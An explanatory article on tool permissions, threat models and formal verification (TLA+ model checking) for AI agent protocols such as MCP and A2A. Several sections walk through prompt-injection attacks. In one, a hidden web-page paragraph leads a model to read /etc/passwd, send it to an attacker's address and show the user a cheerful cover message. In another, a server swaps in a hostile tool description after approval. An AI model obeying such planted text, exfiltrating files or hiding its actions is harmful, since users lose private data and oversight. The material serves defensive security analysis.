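# Formal verification and threat models for tool permissions in AI agent protocols

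## How an AI agent gets permission to use a tool

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by taking actions as well as writing text. The model can act only by asking the surrounding software to run a tool, which is a named function that takes arguments. A tool might search a mailbox, read a file or send a payment. A tool permission is any rule that decides whether the agent may call a given tool with given arguments on someone's behalf. Security researchers study these rules mainly with threat models and formal verification. A threat model describes what needs protection, who the attacker is, what the attacker can do and which parts of the system are trusted. Formal verification uses proof, or an automatic search through the states of a mathematical model of the system, to check whether a rule holds against that attacker.

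Many agents reach their tools over a shared protocol, so developers don't have to write separate code for every pairing of model and tool. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali et al., 2025) calls the Model Context Protocol (MCP) the de facto standard. The AI company Anthropic introduced MCP in late 2024. Developers now download its main software kits nearly half a billion times a month, according to the release announcement for the current revision, named for its date, 2026-07-28 (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

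### From a request to a tool call

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among three kinds of program. The host is the application the user interacts with, such as a chat program or a code editor, and runs the model. It creates clients, each managing the connection to exactly one server. A server offers tools and may be a small program on the user's machine or a service across the internet.

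A server describes each tool in a definition. For an invented tool that turns a file into plain text, a minimal one looks like this:

```json
{
  "name": "file_to_text",
  "description": "Convert a local document to plain text",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "path": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["path"]
  }
}
```

The name identifies the tool in later messages. The description is ordinary English for the model to read. The input schema, written in a standard notation called JSON Schema, defines the arguments. Here the only field is `path`, a required string. The schema does not restrict which path is given, so it accepts the path to a private encryption key as well as the path to a holiday diary.

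Suppose a user asks for a summary of the diary. The client has already fetched the server's list of tools, and the host has placed the descriptions in the model's context, the text from which the model works. The model outputs the name of a tool and a set of arguments. The host parses that output and, if it lets the call through, the client sends the server a message:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
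  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "file_to_text",
    "arguments": { "path": "/home/ana/diary.html" },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

The first lines follow JSON-RPC, a common format that one program uses to ask another to run a function. The `_meta` block gives the protocol version and the optional features that the client supports. The server runs the function and returns the text of the diary. The host adds that text to the context, and the model either writes the summary or outputs another call.

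The server receives very little information in this exchange. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) requires it to process each request on its own and infer nothing from earlier ones. The protocol's design principles also keep the full conversation with the host and prevent one server from seeing into another. These are sensible privacy rules, but a server that receives a well-formed request for a file cannot determine why the model produced it, because only the host has the conversation history.

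A second protocol, Agent2Agent (A2A), lets one agent hand a task to another. Gaire and colleagues describe MCP as the layer for running tools and A2A as the coordination layer above it. A travel agent might pass a hotel booking over A2A to a booking agent, which then calls its payment tool over MCP. The user dealt with the first agent, but the second one holds the tool, so someone has to decide how much of the user's authority the second agent receives. In *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turn this question into a property that software can check: authority must not grow as agents pass work along.

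### MUST, SHOULD and MAY

MCP is a written specification that uses words in capital letters to show how binding each rule is. MUST marks an absolute requirement, SHOULD marks a recommendation that an implementer may set aside for a good reason, and MAY marks a free choice. The definitions come from RFC 2119, an internet standards document, and the November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025) applies them only when the words are in capitals.

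Under the general security principles of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". This "must" is lower-case, so it is not a formal requirement, and the specification acknowledges that the protocol itself cannot enforce these principles. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) uses SHOULD for the corresponding rule, that there should always be a person able to refuse a call. A host that runs every call without consulting anyone can therefore still conform to MCP. Zheng and colleagues report a protocol violation only where an implementation breaks a MUST, and they classify a missed SHOULD as a "recommendation gap".

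### Credential, approval, argument check, sandbox

After a model outputs a tool call, four mechanisms can stop the call before it takes effect. Different people build them, and each uses different information.

A credential proves that a program may act. A server may handle two credentials, a token it receives from the client and a separate one it holds for the service behind it, such as a mail account. For servers reached over the web, MCP builds on OAuth, a standard that lets a user allow one application to use their account at another. *Authorization* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes the sequence. The client sends a request without a token. The server rejects it and can list the required scopes, which are labelled portions of authority such as `files:read`. The client opens the user's browser at an authorization server, the user agrees, and the authorization server issues an access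 token, which the client attaches to every later request. If the agent then tries to write a file, the server can reject the request and list `files:write` as a required scope, and the client can request a broader token.

Scopes are meant to enforce least privilege, the principle that each part of a system should hold only the authority its job needs. However, when the server's refusal names no scopes, the client requests every scope the server advertises. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* defends this fallback because a general-purpose client lacks the knowledge to choose, and leaves the authorization server and the user to narrow the request. This reasoning holds only if servers advertise few scopes, and the same guidance lists advertising all of them as a common mistake. Even a narrow scope such as `files:read` covers every file the server can open, whatever the reason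 for the request, unless the server adds its own rules. Local servers skip this procedure and take their credentials from the environment, the settings a program inherits when it starts.

Credentials also create the risk of a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority tricks into using it. Schneider's *Why MCP security is different* describes the classic form, in which a server acts with elevated rights and cannot tell which user started the request. MCP's documents mostly use the term for a narrower attack on proxy servers, which forward requests to another company's service under one fixed identity. When a user first approves the proxy, the other company's login page stores a cookie that records the consent. An attacker then registers a new client with the proxy and sends the user a link. If the user opens it, the login page sees the cookie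 and skips the consent screen, and the code that unlocks access goes to the attacker. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) therefore requires these proxies to get consent for each newly registered client.

The host handles approval and can pause before a tool call to show it to the user. According to Gaire and colleagues, current research treats this as the primary defence against harmful agent actions, and often the only one, but it depends on the user's attention. *Prompt Injection Meets MCP* (2025), from the security company Snyk, describes a test in which planted text led a model to add a second command to a routine request about cloud storage. The code editor showed an approval prompt, but the testers thought most people would click yes without thinking. This is plausible, though they did not measure it.

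A server can also request confirmation. In the current revision of the protocol, it can answer a call with an `input_required` result containing a question, and the client then repeats the call with the user's answer attached. In the Model Context Protocol's release announcement, the database company Supabase names two uses: confirming the cost of a new project and confirming a query that would delete data. The server's developers, who understand the danger of an operation, write the question, while the host still controls what appears on the screen.

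An argument check compares a tool call's arguments with rules before the tool runs. The simplest such rule is the input schema. A policy, which is a machine-checked set of rules that allows or denies calls, can also reject any path outside one folder or any payment above a limit. The host, the server, or a gateway on the network between them can apply a policy. Web requests now carry the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can allow or refuse a tool without reading the message body. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, GitHub's setup for agent workflows runs its MCP server read-only, sends writes through a separate job with its own permissions, and uses an allow-list at a gateway to limit which tools an agent can see. Servers may also attach annotations that describe how a tool behaves, but clients must not trust these annotations unless they trust the server.

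The last mechanism is the sandbox, a restricted environment in which the operating system limits a program's access to files or the network. A local server without one runs with the same rights as the client that started it. A sandbox is the most robust of the four mechanisms because it does not depend on the model's output or the user's attention. But a file server needs access to at least one folder to be useful, and the sandbox permits every read within that folder without distinguishing between them.

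The 2026-07-28 revision contains firm requirements for some of these mechanisms and almost nothing about others. The sandbox entry in the table comes from the accompanying security guidance.

| | Required | Recommended | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential | With OAuth, a server accepts only tokens issued for it and never forwards them | OAuth over the web, credentials from the environment for local servers, and the fewest scopes needed | Whether to use authorization at all |
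| User's approval | No rule for individual calls | A person able to refuse any call, with prompts for sensitive operations and the arguments on display | The form of the interaction |
| Argument check | Servers validate all inputs and implement access controls | Clients check results before the model receives them | What the access rules contain, and in what language |
| Sandbox | No rule | Clients start local servers with minimal rights | The technology |

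Most of the mandatory rules apply to the server. Only the host has the conversation history, but the rules for how it decides on individual calls are mainly recommendations.

### A web page that reads a file

A language model receives the user's request, the tool descriptions and the results of earlier calls as one body of text. Nothing in that text reliably separates instructions from material to work on. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing text where the model will read it and treat it as an instruction. The text can be in a document, an email or a web page. The security company Trail of Bits points out in *Jumping the line* (2025) that it can also be in a tool description, which lets a hostile server influence the model before anyone has called one of its tools.

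Snyk built a small agent to show how an attacker can exploit this. The agent ran OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini model in an open-source chat program connected to two MCP servers. One server fetches web pages, and the other converts web pages and local files to Markdown, a simple text format.

1. The user asks the agent to fetch a web page, and the model outputs a call to the fetch tool.
2. The page contains a paragraph that browsers hide from human readers. The fetch server returns it with the rest, and the host adds everything to the context.
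3. The hidden paragraph contains an instruction to convert `/etc/passwd`, the computer's list of user accounts. The model outputs that call, and the file server returns the contents.
4. The paragraph also supplies a web address on the attacker's machine, with an instruction to append the file's contents and fetch the result. The model calls the fetch tool again, and the contents reach the attacker as part of the address.

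No confirmation ever appeared, and the hidden paragraph included a cheerful line for the model to show the user instead of saying what it had done.

Zheng and colleagues observe that no message in this chain is malformed. The tools are meant to fetch pages, read files and request addresses. Of the four mechanisms, only approval could have stopped the attack, and only if the user noticed that a request to fetch a page had turned into a request to read a system file. The attacker needs no stolen credential, because the file server already has the right to read the file. The argument check passes because the argument is a string, as the schema requires. Even if separate sandboxes limited the fetch server to the network and the file server to files, the data would still get out, because it travels between them through the model's context.

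The file server is partly at fault. Snyk reported its willingness to open any path as a vulnerability, and the maintainers accepted a fix. Zheng and colleagues argue, correctly, that such a fix leaves the larger problem in place. Even if the tool could open only the project folder, the hidden paragraph could name a contract stored there. The missing rule is that text from the web must not cause the agent to read a private file and send it out. The fetch server controls network access, the file server controls conversion, and the host selects the tools, so no single component is responsible for a rule that covers all three steps. The agent is a confused deputy in the general sense of the term, because it has the user's authority to read the file and uses it on behalf of whoever wrote the web page.

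Rules of this kind are hard to get right. Anthropic limited the web tool in its Claude chat program to exact addresses that the user had typed or that a companion tool had returned. This was meant to prevent injected text from directing the tool to a made-up address containing private data. In August 2026 the programmer Simon Willison, who had been impressed by the design, reported that Ayush Paul had found a hole in it (Willison, 2026).

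### What a proof is about

Formal verification begins with a model, which here means a precise and simplified description of the system: the states it can be in and the steps that lead from one state to another. (The language model is only one part of what such a description covers.) For the attack above, four yes-or-no variables are enough. Let *U* mean that the context contains untrusted text, *P* that it contains private file contents, *S* that a message to an outside address is leaving, and *A* that the user has approved that message. The property to check is then

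*S* ∧ *U* ∧ *P* ⇒ *A*

or in words: if a message leaves while the context holds both untrusted text and private contents, the user has approved it. A property that must hold in every reachable state is called an invariant. With no guard on sending, this one fails in three steps. Fetching the page makes *U* true, reading the file makes *P* true, and the next fetch makes *S* true while *A* is still false. Such a sequence is a counterexample. If the host instead blocks every message that would break the formula, no sequence of steps can violate it, and that is a proof.

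Both results hold only for the model. A counterexample may come from a simplification in the model, so Zheng and colleagues sort the ones their software finds into behaviour that the specification permits and errors in their own model, and replay them against real software where they can. A proof, in turn, may not cover behaviour that the model leaves out. The guard protects an actual agent only if the host sets *U* every time untrusted text comes in, including text inside a tool description, and only if every outgoing message passes through the guard. If the file server has its own network connection that the model omits, the file can still be sent out through that connection, even though the proof is correct.

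## Threat models written for agent protocols

A proof about tool permissions holds only for the system and attacker described in its threat model. In 2026, industry groups, a US intelligence agency and several university teams published threat models for MCP, A2A or both. Most are lists of threats, but a few define an attacker precisely enough to use in a proof. They differ on which parts of an agent system to trust, so a permission rule that is safe under one can be unsafe under another.

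### What a threat model has to state

Besides the assets, the attacker, the attacker's abilities and the trusted parts, a usable threat model states a security goal, the property that the defence must maintain. If 𝒜 is the set of attackers that the model allows, *T* the trusted parts and φ the goal, a proof establishes

∀*A* ∈ 𝒜: *T* ∥ *A* ⊨ φ

or in words: when the trusted parts run alongside any allowed attacker, the goal always holds. Moving a component out of *T* hands it to the attacker, which makes the claim stronger and the proof harder.

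Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026), in *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*, give a compact example. An agent must authorise a payment through a bank-approved provider, but a second server offers a tool with the same name. The attacker can run a server and get it listed wherever legitimate servers appear. The attacker cannot compromise the host, break cryptography or intercept network traffic. The goal is that a call meant for the approved provider never runs on the attacker's server. A single stray call refutes a goal this specific, and the team observed many. (When the two descriptions were identical and the client chose at random, about half the calls went astray, as one would expect.)

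Two attacks are useful for comparing the published threat models. In the first, the web page with the hidden paragraph led an agent to read a local file and send it out. For the second, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), an information sheet that the US National Security Agency released in May, recounts a demonstration in which a client was connected to a trusted WhatsApp server and a hostile one. The hostile server offered a harmless tool at installation. After the tool's second use, the server switched to a description that the user never saw, containing instructions for the model, which then exposed the user's messages.

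### Lists of threats

STRIDE, which Microsoft engineers devised in the late 1990s, is the oldest scheme still used in these models. The letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. An analyst draws the system's components and the data that flows between them, then asks which of the six could happen at each point. This works well for finding a missing login or an unsigned file. The web-page attack is harder to find this way, because nobody impersonates the fetch server or alters a message. An analyst can classify it as elevation of privilege, since the page's author can use the user's authority, but only after recognising that text on a page can change what the system does.

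MAESTRO, which Ken Huang introduced through the Cloud Security Alliance in 2025, addresses this by starting from the structure of an AI agent. It divides a system into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the wider ecosystem of agents. The analyst looks for threats within each layer and across layers. The web-page attack crosses at least three layers, because text enters with the data, changes the model's output and causes the framework to run a tool. Because MAESTRO is a method, its users still have to specify the attacker and which parts of the system are trusted.

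The most detailed industry list is the Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), with contributors from Anthropic, Google, IBM, Amazon and other companies. The paper gives its total as nearly forty threats in twelve categories, but its numbering stops at 34. It classifies seven as specific to MCP and eight as familiar threats that take a different form there. The other 19 are conventional, such as stolen tokens, unsafe file paths and missing payload limits. Much of MCP security is therefore ordinary software security, for which engineers already know the remedies.

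One of the seven specific threats is overreliance on the language model. A developer writes a tool that can do almost anything and assumes that the model will call it sensibly. The paper recommends narrow tools, such as one that runs a prepared database query instead of one that accepts any query. It also argues that a new threat model is needed because existing frameworks, including MAESTRO, assume that components follow predefined logic. This seems unfair to MAESTRO, which has a layer for the model, but it is a reasonable criticism of older methods.

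OWASP, a non-profit best known for its list of common web security flaws, also has a list for MCP. Its ten entries include exposed secrets, tool poisoning, unapproved "shadow" servers and missing audit records. The entry closest to tool permissions is scope creep, in which temporary or loosely defined permissions expand over time until an agent has far more authority than it needs. More than 100 researchers and practitioners contributed to a separate OWASP list for agents in general. Its first entry is goal hijack, where malicious content changes an agent's objectives, according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*. The second is the misuse of legitimate tools. Developers can use these lists to identify risks, but an entry such as "tool poisoning" doesn't specify whether the attacker wrote the tool, broke into its server or only supplied text that it returned.

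Academic taxonomies go further in this respect. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) identifies 23 attack vectors in seven categories. It assigns each one an attacker, usually the tool's developer or an outsider, and an entry point: the tool interface, the transport, the server, or the combination of several servers. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), published a month earlier, lists 38 threat categories and maps them to STRIDE and the OWASP lists.

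There are lists of 10, 23, 34 and 38 threats for largely the same protocol, and they differ mostly in how finely each author divides the subject. The Coalition for Secure AI, for example, separates prompt injection from poisoned content in a data source, but its definition of prompt injection includes instructions hidden in resources, so a web page containing such instructions belongs under both. These divisions affect any percentage calculated from a list. Acharya and Gupta report that no existing defence covers more than 34% of the threats and that their own design covers 91%, or 21 of 23. Splitting one entry into three would change both figures. They also count prompt injection through tools among the 21, although elsewhere they place injections that get past semantic analysis outside their scope. They acknowledge that the 91% is theoretical and that nobody has built the design.

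Anbiaee and colleagues examine MCP, A2A and two less common protocols, Agora and the Agent Network Protocol, for twelve weaknesses across three stages: setting up a component, running it and updating it. To rank the risks, they give each weakness a likelihood *L* and an impact *I*, each from 1 to 3, and calculate the risk as *R* = *L* × *I*. A risk of 1 or 2 is low, 3 or 4 is medium, and 6 or 9 is high. The method comes from a general guide by NIST, the US standards institute. Their sources of threat include accidents, such as configuration errors and mismatched versions, which many attack-centred models omit.

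The authors based the scores on their reading of the designs because they judged that there were too few public deployments to use incident data. Some of that reading is disputable. For example, they attribute one of MCP's risks to agents sharing the whole context with tools, but MCP's design principles keep the full conversation with the host. A carelessly built host can still leak it, but that is a weakness in the host rather than in MCP.

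Threat lists also go out of date as protocols change. The Coalition for Secure AI analysed the June and November 2025 revisions of MCP, in which a client and server kept a continuing session, and several of the threats it lists involve stolen or replayed sessions. Acharya and Gupta also list session hijacking. Since July 2026 the protocol has required servers to process each request independently, so entries about MCP's own sessions now matter mainly for software that still runs an older revision.

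### Attackers defined for proofs

Researchers who verify protocols usually start from the Dolev-Yao attacker, named after Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao, who described it in the early 1980s. This attacker controls the network and can read, delay, delete, replay or forge any message, but cannot break cryptography. A short set of rules defines what the attacker can learn. If *K* is the attacker's present knowledge and {*m*}ₖ is a message *m* encrypted with the key *k*, then

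*K* ⊢ {*m*}ₖ and *K* ⊢ *k* ⇒ *K* ⊢ *m*

which means that an attacker who has the encrypted message and the key can obtain the contents. No rule yields *m* from the encrypted message alone. Software can apply such rules again and again to search for a sequence of messages that reveals a secret or lets the attacker pass as someone else.

The approach assumes that honest participants respond to each message in a fixed way. A bank's payment software does not make a second payment because the comment field asks for one, but a language model may. If it does, the attacker needs neither a key nor control of the network.

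Zheng and colleagues therefore give the Dolev-Yao attacker three more abilities. The attacker can inject instructions through tool results, web pages or messages from other agents. It can forge or inflate claims about capabilities, as when a hostile agent advertises a skill it lacks. It can also amplify authority through delegation or a chain of tools, so that the last agent in the chain can do more than the user allowed the first to do.

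A cautious analyst can represent injected text by assuming that once untrusted text has entered the context, the model may output any call to any available tool. A proof based on this assumption holds however susceptible the model is to injection. But the search for attacks will also find ones that a well-trained model would nearly always resist, and a rule strong enough to stop them all may block useful work.

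Zheng and colleagues assume secure transport, so their analysis mostly leaves out eavesdropping and tampering in transit. They check five layers above transport: message format, session lifecycle, identity and capabilities, the influence of content on actions, and the audit record. Their analysis differs from older protocol verification mostly in the fourth layer, where a well-formed message from an authenticated sender can still cause harm.

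*A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman et al., 2026) assumes an attacker who obeys every rule of the A2A specification. The attacker has logged in properly and acts as a client, as a remote agent that receives tasks, or as an intermediary between two other parties. Full compliance means satisfying every MUST and SHOULD and enabling every optional safeguard, such as signing the card in which an agent describes itself. This assumption makes each finding hard to dismiss, because telling developers to follow the specification will not stop an attack that succeeds when everyone already does.

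A vulnerability is defined as a triple (π, ρ, φ), where π is a sequence of permitted steps, ρ is the security property that the sequence breaks, and φ is the missing safeguard (here φ does not mean the goal). A fully compliant party must be able to take every step in π, no rule of any strength may prevent the sequence, and the specification itself must state ρ as a goal. The team found eleven such vulnerabilities. In one, an agent advertises false skills, receives a task with confidential data and returns made-up results, and no rule requires anyone to verify the advertised skills.

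This attacker never sends a malformed message or exploits a server that skips a required check, so a specification that passes the test can still have insecure implementations. Because the definition only counts violations of a stated goal, a protocol has fewer vulnerabilities if its specification states fewer or weaker goals. An extended Dolev-Yao attacker, which can break rules, is better for testing software, while the compliant attacker is better for finding missing rules.

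The table compares the threat models on the five points. The entry for Anbiaee and colleagues describes their payment experiment, because they deliberately leave the attacker abstract in their wider survey.

| Model | Protects | Attacker and abilities | Trusts | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition for Secure AI | Data, credentials, tools and budgets | Outsiders, hostile servers, other customers, sometimes the machine's operator | Varies with the deployment | Reduce 34 threats |
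| OWASP, MCP list | Secrets, permissions and context | An unspecified adversary, helped by careless deployment | Not stated | Reduce ten risks |
| MAESTRO | Chosen by the analyst | Chosen by the analyst, layer by layer | Chosen by the analyst | Chosen by the analyst |
| NSA | Sensitive data and the systems that run tools | People who supply hostile input or run hostile servers | No component's output | Safer deployment |
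| Anbiaee and colleagues | A payment call | Runs a listed server, cannot break into the host or intercept traffic | Host, network and cryptography | The call never reaches the wrong server |
| Acharya and Gupta | Tool definitions, data, privileges and context | Tool developers, outsiders and servers | The approved definition, and traffic within a trust domain | Four formal properties |
| Zheng and colleagues | Authority, content flow, consent and audit | Injects text, forges capability claims, amplifies delegation | Transport | Invariants for each protocol |
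| Lotfi and colleagues | The security goals stated for A2A | An authenticated party that follows every rule | Cryptography | No permitted sequence breaks a stated goal |

### Two attacks and four candidates for trust

Most of the models cover both attacks, but they describe the cause differently. The MAESTRO row below is one plausible reading, since the method leaves the classification to the analyst.

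| Model | Server that changes its tool description | Web page with hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition for Secure AI | Tool poisoning and an update attack | Poisoned content and prompt injection |
| OWASP, MCP list | Tool poisoning | Prompt injection through context |
| MAESTRO | A threat from the agent ecosystem | A threat that crosses the data, model and framework layers |
| NSA | A weak approval workflow | Tool output that the next component trusts |
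| Anbiaee and colleagues | A "rug pull", in which a tool turns hostile after gaining trust | No direct entry; the nearest is weak control of data exchange |
| Acharya and Gupta | Mutation after approval | A poisoned return value and a chain of harmless tools |
| Zheng and colleagues | Injected text and a false capability claim | Injected text |
| Lotfi and colleagues | Only an A2A counterpart, a remote agent with false claims | Outside the model, unless the text arrives in an A2A message |

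The user's approval is the clearest point of disagreement. Acharya and Gupta make it the reference point for a property that they call tool integrity. For every call to a tool *t* at step *i*,

defᵢ(*t*) = def_approved(*t*)

so the tool's definition at the time of the call must equal the one that the user approved. The host can enforce this by storing a hash, a short fingerprint of the definition, and comparing it before each call. In the WhatsApp case the comparison would fail as soon as the description changed, and the host could stop the call. But if the description had contained the instructions from the start and the user had clicked yes, the property would hold and the messages would still leak. It would also hold if the server kept its description and changed its code, which the authors list as an open problem.

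The Coalition for Secure AI has less confidence in approval. It counts approval fatigue as a threat and advises that safe operation should not depend on the user alone. It still suggests that organisations stop ordinary users from turning off confirmation prompts, so it regards approval as useful but insufficient. The NSA adds that an approved server can often gain new capabilities or access to more data without a new prompt. The hash comparison is still useful because it ensures that an old approval cannot cover a new definition, but it does not guarantee that the tool is safe.

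The threat models differ less in how they treat the language model. The Coalition for Secure AI advises treating all model output as untrusted input, and Zheng and colleagues assume that injected text can steer the model. Acharya and Gupta exclude attacks on the model's internal reasoning because their framework works at the protocol level. In the payment experiment, Anbiaee and colleagues replaced the model with fixed selection rules, which made the cause of each wrong call easy to identify but removed the weakness that the web page exploits.

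The threat models disagree more sharply about servers. Lotfi and colleagues call MCP servers subordinate tool providers under full host control, in contrast to A2A agents, whose internal workings other agents cannot see. That fairly describes who sends the requests, but a host does not control the code on someone else's computer, and the hostile server in the WhatsApp case was an MCP server. The NSA takes nearly the opposite position, that a component's output remains untrusted even after vetting.

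Acharya and Gupta fall between these positions. They group servers into trust domains, each with a common policy, and treat communication within a domain as trusted. A company might put its fetch server and its file server in one domain because it has reviewed the code of both. Text from a web page written by a stranger would then arrive from a trusted server. Their data confinement property restricts only flows between domains, so sending a file out through the fetch server would not violate it. A stricter property, context isolation, would catch the transfer because it prohibits information from one server from influencing a call to another without permission. It would also catch a user's own request to save a web page to a file, unless the policy made an exception. NSA's position is safer on this question because reviewing a server's code reveals little about the text the server will fetch.

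Nearly every proposed defence needs a trustworthy host, since some program has to store the approved hash, run the check and block the call. Zheng and colleagues assume neither that the host is malicious nor that it applies a rule which no specification assigns to it. The Coalition for Secure AI also considers the underlying machine, and tells organisations to run MCP servers and clients in trusted execution environments, areas of a processor that even the machine's operator cannot normally read or alter. These would protect a server's credentials from a dishonest cloud administrator but would do nothing about the web page, because the code inside the protected area would be working as designed.

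### One threat model or several

None of these documents is a standard. The Coalition for Secure AI's governing board approved its paper on 8 January 2026, but the text is still headed "Status: Draft" and labeled a non-standards-track product. The NSA's sheet consists of recommendations. OWASP's MCP list was still in beta in late November 2026, with a final release to follow. MAESTRO is a method that anyone may adopt, and the academic models are not binding. A developer can follow every mandatory rule of MCP without reading any of these documents. They do influence one another, and the NSA's sheet cites the coalition's work as closely related.

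Acharya and Gupta argue for a single threat model. Without a common vocabulary, they say, organisations cannot assess a deployment systematically, and nobody can compare defences that assume different attackers. They point to three test suites for MCP attacks whose categories do not match. Their complaint is justified, although the new taxonomy they propose adds another set of categories for now.

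Proofs are a stronger reason to share assumptions. Suppose one company proves that its file server opens only files in a permitted folder, assuming that the host sends only calls the user wanted. Another company proves that its host never sends private text to an outside address, assuming that servers have no network connections. Both proofs can be correct, but if a customer connects this host to a file server that has a network connection, and a web page injects a call, both assumptions fail and neither proof guarantees that the file stays private. With a shared threat model, the companies would have found the mismatch before anyone combined the products.

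The Coalition for Secure AI describes three deployment patterns and argues that each needs its own threat model. When client and server run on one laptop, the server usually has the user's own permissions, so hostile server code is a serious danger and a sandbox is essential. When one customer uses a dedicated remote server, the connection needs authentication and encryption, and the client has to store its credentials safely. When many customers share a server, the worst failure may be one customer reading another's data, a danger that barely exists on the laptop. A single model for all three would either include rules about other customers that laptop users don't need or leave out the risks between customers on a shared server.

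A2A also differs because an agent that delegates a task cannot see which tools the remote agent calls. A rule that requires the host to inspect every call therefore has no direct equivalent for the remote agent's calls. Even a perfect model of MCP would have to treat the remote agent as a separate party with its own authority.

A small common threat model would probably work better if each deployment added a statement of what it trusts. The common model would include at least an attacker who controls text in a tool result and a server that changes after approval, since almost any agent with outside tools can meet both. A laptop user might trust the operating system but no third-party server, while a hospital that rents a shared server might have to trust the provider's separation of customers but not its administrators. These statements would let a customer check whether a vendor's proof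 applies to the system the customer runs.

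## Model checking the specifications

Formal verification needs a precise model, but the specifications of MCP and A2A consist mostly of English prose. In 2026 two teams converted that prose into state machines and searched them for attacks. Zheng and colleagues built a tool called AgentThread, applied it to five protocols and replayed many of the resulting attacks on real software. Lotfi and colleagues examined only A2A, but in far more detail. Most of the weaknesses in both studies come from rules missing from the specifications, and relatively few from software that breaks an existing rule.

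### From prose to a state machine

AgentThread's users begin by collecting a protocol's documents, message schemas, examples and official software. When these sources conflict, the tool gives priority to the specification text, then the schemas, then the software, and then the examples. If this order doesn't resolve a conflict, the tool records it as an ambiguity.

The next step is to extract clauses, which are statements that affect behaviour, safety or authority. Each clause gets a record of its source, the party it binds, its modality (MUST, SHOULD, MAY or not specified) and whether it has more than one legitimate reading. Software generates candidate records, and a validator rejects any whose text does not appear in the source. The team obtained 37 clauses for MCP and 17 for A2A.

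The clauses become typed transitions, which are records with fixed fields for who acts, what triggers the step, and which variables it reads and changes. One example is the file read in the web-page attack that Snyk demonstrated with two MCP servers. Its actor is the agent's host, its trigger is a call to the file tool, and its effect is to set a variable named `local_file_read` to true. The team marked its modality "not specified" because it found no clause in MCP on whether a host may read a file after loading an untrusted page.

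A compiler then turns the records into TLA+, a language that the computer scientist Leslie Lamport designed for describing systems as states and steps. A TLA+ model has a formula `Init` for the starting state and a formula `Next` for the permitted steps, combined as

```tla
Init /\ [][Next]_vars
```

or in words: the system starts as `Init` requires, and every later step either follows `Next` or changes nothing. An ambiguous clause becomes several alternative steps, so the search covers each reading. The compiler also separates steps that the protocol allows, accidents such as an expiring token, and moves by the attacker. Anyone who reads a failing trace can therefore see whether it needs an attacker at all.

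### A leak in three steps

The following model of Snyk's attack is a simplified illustration, much smaller than the ones AgentThread generates, but it has the same parts.

```tla
CONSTANT Files                      \* here {diary, accounts}
VARIABLES web, ok, read, leaked

Init == web = FALSE /\ ok = {} /\ read = {} /\ leaked = {}

FetchPage   == web' = TRUE /\ UNCHANGED <<ok, read, leaked>>
Approve(f)  == ok' = ok \union {f} /\ UNCHANGED <<web, read, leaked>>
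ReadFile(f) == read' = read \union {f} /\ UNCHANGED <<web, ok, leaked>>
SendOut     == leaked' = (IF web THEN leaked \union read ELSE leaked)
               /\ UNCHANGED <<web, ok, read>>

Next == FetchPage \/ SendOut \/ \E f \in Files : Approve(f) \/ ReadFile(f)

NoLeak == leaked \subseteq ok
```

A prime marks a variable's value after the step. The variable `web` becomes true once text from a web page enters the model's context. The set `ok` holds the files that the user has approved for sending, `read` holds the files whose contents are in the context, and `leaked` holds those that left the machine while web text was also there. The invariant `NoLeak` requires the user to have approved every file in `leaked`. It fails after three steps:

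| Step | `web` | `ok` | `read` | `leaked` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | FALSE | {} | {} | {} |
| `FetchPage` | TRUE | {} | {} | {} |
| `ReadFile(accounts)` | TRUE | {} | {accounts} | {} |
| `SendOut` | TRUE | {} | {accounts} | {accounts} |

TLC, the model checker for TLA+, finds such traces by searching outward from the starting state until it reaches a state that breaks the invariant. This model grows from 52 reachable states with two files to more than 61 million with ten, and such growth is why researchers keep their models small.

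Adding the guard `~web \/ read \subseteq ok` to `SendOut` fixes the leak. `SendOut` can then run only when the context contains no web text or the user has approved every file in it. TLC can confirm `NoLeak` for two files, but a short argument proves it for any number. `leaked` starts empty, the guarded `SendOut` adds only files already in `ok`, and no step removes a file from `ok`, so `leaked` is always a subset of `ok`.

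AgentThread also tests each counterexample on real software. For every protocol, a programmer writes an adapter that maps the model's actions to calls in a software development kit (SDK), the library developers use to build clients and servers. The tool runs the calls in order and checks the invariant after each one. Some counterexamples cannot run, for example because the SDK has no function for revoking a credential. The team then inspects the source code to confirm that the mechanism is missing, and reports this separately from observed behaviour.

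### Thirty-five findings in five protocols

Besides MCP and A2A, Zheng and colleagues analysed the Agent Communication Protocol, the Agent Network Protocol (which gives agents verifiable identities) and the Agent Client Protocol (which connects code editors to coding agents). They applied eleven checks to each of the five protocols, 55 in total, on areas such as message format, user consent, delegation and audit records.

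| Protocol | Failed in specification and software | Failed in specification only | Passed | Not applicable or not checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| A2A | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Agent Network Protocol | 0 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Agent Communication Protocol | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Agent Client Protocol | 0 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 12 | 23 | 10 | 10 |

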